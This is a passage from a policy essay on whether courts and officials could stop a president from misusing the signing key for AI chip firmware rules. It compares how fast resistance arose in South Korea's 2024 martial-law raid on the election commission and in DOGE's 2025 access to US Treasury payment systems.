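South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all members of parliament asks him to. Soldiers had also gone to the parliament building, and lawmakers had to get past them to vote. GIGA, a German research institute, says a delay in mobilising the military gave lawmakers time. They voted about two and a half hours after soldiers entered the commission, and Yoon complied three and a half hours later.

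Parliament impeached Yoon on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him on 4 April 2025, 122 days after the raid. One of its five grounds was the attack on the election commission's independence (Daum's *Fate sealed*). The court found that Yoon told his defence minister to use troops to inspect the commission's computers, and that the troops searched the premises without a warrant (The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, in English). In response to Yoon's defence, the court said that the mere suspicion of fraud was not an immediate crisis, and that the commission had said it fixed most of its security weaknesses before the 2024 election (*The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, also in English).

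In February 2026 a Seoul trial court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison. Kim, the former defence minister, received 30 years. The sentences, which were open to appeal, may discourage the next president from trying the same thing. But they came more than 14 months after the raid, long enough for four successive three-month chip rules to expire.

### The official who would not stop a payment

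The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service makes about 88 per cent of the US government's payments, worth $5.46 trillion a year. An agency that owes money sends the bureau a payment file and certifies that the payment is proper. The bureau checks the file for signs of error or fraud, raises any doubts with the agency, and makes the certified payments. Here too, the body with the legal right to decide doesn't run the system that carries out its decisions.

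On 24 January 2025, four days after Donald Trump's inauguration, the Treasury's chief of staff told senior officials to give DOGE access to the payment systems so that it could freeze foreign aid, according to *Agency Breakdown Treasury Department* (2026), a chronology by the campaign group Revolving Door Project. David Lebryk, the department's most senior career official and its acting secretary at the time, replied that he did not think the Treasury could lawfully stop a payment an agency had certified. CNN reported that he suggested the State Department withdraw the payments itself, which would carry less legal risk. Tom Krause, a software executive who led DOGE's team at the Treasury, answered that Lebryk himself might face legal risk if he did not comply.

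A week later Lebryk announced in an email that he was retiring after 36 years of federal service (Bloomberg Law's *Overseer of Federal Payments System Leaves Treasury in Trump Era* (2025)). But two Democratic senators, Warren and Wyden (2026), cite press reports that the new Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, helped push him out. On 13 February Krause took over Lebryk's duties while remaining chief executive of his software company.

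### Reading, changing and stopping

Early press reports suggested that DOGE had taken control of federal payments. Court records and a later audit show something narrower.

| Power | Who had it | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading payment data | Marko Elez, an engineer on the DOGE team, directly; Krause by watching staff at their screens | The team sent some data outside the Treasury |
| Editing copies of the software | Elez | He could not publish changes to the live systems |
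| Changing live payment data | Elez's account, for about a day | GAO found no changes |
| Stopping payments | The State Department, through a process the team helped to build | One payment held by 10 February |

Elez received a laptop and copies of the source code on 28 January. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), an audit that does not name the two men, found that the bureau gave his account access to two payment systems on 31 January and a reporting system on 3 February. The bureau removed all of this access on 6 February, when he resigned after a newspaper linked him to racist social media posts. Warren and Wyden say he had improper access for over a year, but the audit they cite shows that he had access for about a week.

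The most serious error was that an administrator gave Elez's account the power to change or delete data in the Secure Payment System, in which agencies certify payments. He was supposed only to read the data. Whoever filed the access request had switched it several times between "read-only" and "read/write", and the last version before approval said "read/write". The bureau corrected the error the next day. GAO reports that Elez got his login details only on 5 February, so he could not have used the extra power. At a chip authority, one day with the wrong permissions on the signing machine could be long enough for someone to misuse it.

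Read access also caused problems. On 30 January Elez emailed colleagues at another agency a file with the names of more than 350 people and what the government had paid them. The file was password-protected, but he included the password in the same email. The bureau found out only when it examined his laptop after he left. It still cannot list everything Krause saw, because he looked over other people's shoulders, which leaves no log under his own name. A chip authority would have the same difficulty if its staff showed a visitor draft rules or security flaws on their screens.

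Neither man had to change any data to stop payments. Staff and the DOGE team set up a search for incoming files from four foreign-aid accounts and sent copies to the State Department for review. According to Judge Vargas's injunction ruling, *Opinion and Order* (2025), the search flagged four files on 7 February, and the bureau paid them the same day after the State Department cleared them. It flagged another on 10 February, which the State Department asked the bureau not to pay. The team's work did not interrupt any payments from the US Agency for International Development, the main aid agency, because the State Department had decided to review those before they reached the Treasury. This was close to what Lebryk had recommended. The State Department already had the authority to withhold the payments, so the administration could get most of what it wanted that way.

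### What the judges restricted

The first court order came on 6 February, in a lawsuit by unions and advocacy groups. It allowed only two members of the DOGE team, Krause and Elez, to have access, and only to read data (Associated Press' *DOGE Was Tasked With Stopping Treasury Payments to USAID*). Nineteen states sued the next day. Early on 8 February, before hearing from the government, another judge barred political appointees and other outsiders from the payment systems altogether. Three days later Judge Vargas clarified that the order did not cover Bessent or other Senate-confirmed officials.

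On 21 February Vargas replaced the emergency order with an injunction that kept the DOGE team out. The states had also asked her to forbid any process for stopping payments for reasons outside the Treasury's lawful business. She refused because the harm they had shown was the exposure of their bank details, and a remedy had to fit the harm. The hold of 10 February therefore does not seem to have broken the court order in force at the time.

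She allowed one new team member in on 11 April, after the Treasury had trained and vetted him, and three more on 27 May. She also stopped requiring the Treasury to ask her about each person, but kept the rest of the injunction. The government appealed at the end of July 2025. Underwood, Murdukhayeva and colleagues (2026) argued in *Brief for State Appellees* that the judges should dismiss the appeal because DOGE no longer existed. According to Democracy Docket, the appeal was still pending in August 2026, more than 18 months after the first order.

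The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and neighbouring states, has thrown out two similar orders. The first, in August 2025, was an injunction that covered the Treasury and two other agencies. In April 2026 the full court threw out limits on DOGE's access to Social Security records because the challengers had not shown that they would probably suffer irreparable harm without the limits (Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026)). A chip owner could more easily show such harm if her machines had locked, but not if the president had only exempted a project of his own.

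### How much can happen before anyone intervenes?

| Event | Time after access began |
|---|---|
| South Korea: parliament votes to end martial law | About 2 hours 30 minutes |
| South Korea: soldiers leave the headquarters | About 3 hours 20 minutes |
| South Korea: Constitutional Court rules | 122 days |
| Treasury: first court order limits access | 9 days |
| Treasury: court bars the DOGE team | 11 days |

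The Treasury figures count from 28 January, when Elez received the source code. Each would be three days shorter if counted from 31 January, when the bureau first gave his account access to payment data. The states got their order within about a day of suing, which is quick for American courts. Most of the delay came before they sued, while outsiders were finding out what was happening.

Nobody can say how long a chip update would take, because no flexHEG chip is in use. Making a digital signature takes well under a second once the file is ready and the operators have unlocked the module. The unknowns are how long engineers would need to write and test the firmware, how long a large data centre would need to load it, whether the chips would have to stop running during installation, and whether designers would build in a waiting period. Yoon had soldiers in place before he declared martial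 law, and a president could similarly have the firmware written before he took the key.

The time also depends on whether a data centre's operators want the update. If the president wanted an exemption for a data centre running his own project, its operators would install the update willingly, perhaps within hours, and even the 2.5 hours that South Korea's parliament needed could be too long. A company hostile to the president could delay a harsh new rule by leaving the update uninstalled until its current rules expired. That might be three months away, in which case the 11 days that the American courts took would be soon enough. So courts have a better chance of stopping a president who uses a stolen key against his opponents than one who uses it to free himself from a limit.

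A late ruling also helps less with chips than with payment data. Judges could order the Treasury to close Elez's account, and the bureau could do it at once. But if the first stolen update removed the lawful signers from the chips' list, a judge would have to make the new signers reverse it.

### Do people obey the law or the president?

A lawyer might reply that the law restrains a president long before a case reaches court. A president needs soldiers, engineers and clerks to search a server room or sign a file, and they ask themselves whether an order is lawful, partly because they may have to answer for it later. On this view, clear legal protection for a keyholder is valuable even if no judge could act in time.

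South Korea offers the best evidence for this. The counterintelligence teams stayed outside after military lawyers objected, and they did not take the servers. The Constitutional Court said parliament could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. The vote also showed everyone, clearly and publicly, what the law required. The soldiers left the commission about 50 minutes after the vote, though Yoon did not lift martial law for another two and a half hours.

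But the first ten soldiers obeyed orders and entered a building the president had no right to search. The commission's constitutional status did not slow them. Elite units have often trained to act fast on little information, and a president planning a raid would choose people he expected to obey. The legal doubts that saved the servers arose in the second wave of troops, and a first wave might already have taken a chip authority's key.

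The Treasury case is also mixed. Lebryk refused on legal grounds, and career staff then limited what the newcomers could do by giving Elez a monitored laptop and, apart from the mistake, read-only access. The administration also obeyed the judges. GAO found that the order kept the whole DOGE team out of the payment systems from 8 February to 11 April. But Lebryk's refusal delayed the administration by only a few days, and he left within a week. Because he retired, his civil service protection as a career official was never tested. The bureau's staff kept working and helped build the search for foreign-aid payments. They had a fair legal reason, since the State Department would make the final decision, but their work also shows how an administration can redesign a request until conscientious people feel able to carry it out.

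Krause's warning points to a further weakness in the lawyer's reply. Officials often have to decide before any court has ruled, and a superior can tell them that refusing would be unlawful. If the attorney general sent the head of a signing office an opinion in favour of an exemption, that official would be in a harder position than Lebryk, who could at least rely on a long-established division of duties between the Treasury and other agencies.

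The number of people whose help a president needs probably matters as much as what they believe. Yoon's plan required hundreds of soldiers and police at several sites, so many people had a chance to hesitate, ask a lawyer or arrive late. A chip update might need only two operators and an engineer. If each person independently had a one in five chance of refusing an unlawful order, a group of three would all comply about half the time, and a group of 20 about once in 87 attempts. The true odds would differ because people influence one another and a president can replace those who refuse. Requiring more people for each signature would still create more chances for someone to refuse an unlawful order, but it would also give a president more people to remove if he wanted to stop the signing altogether.
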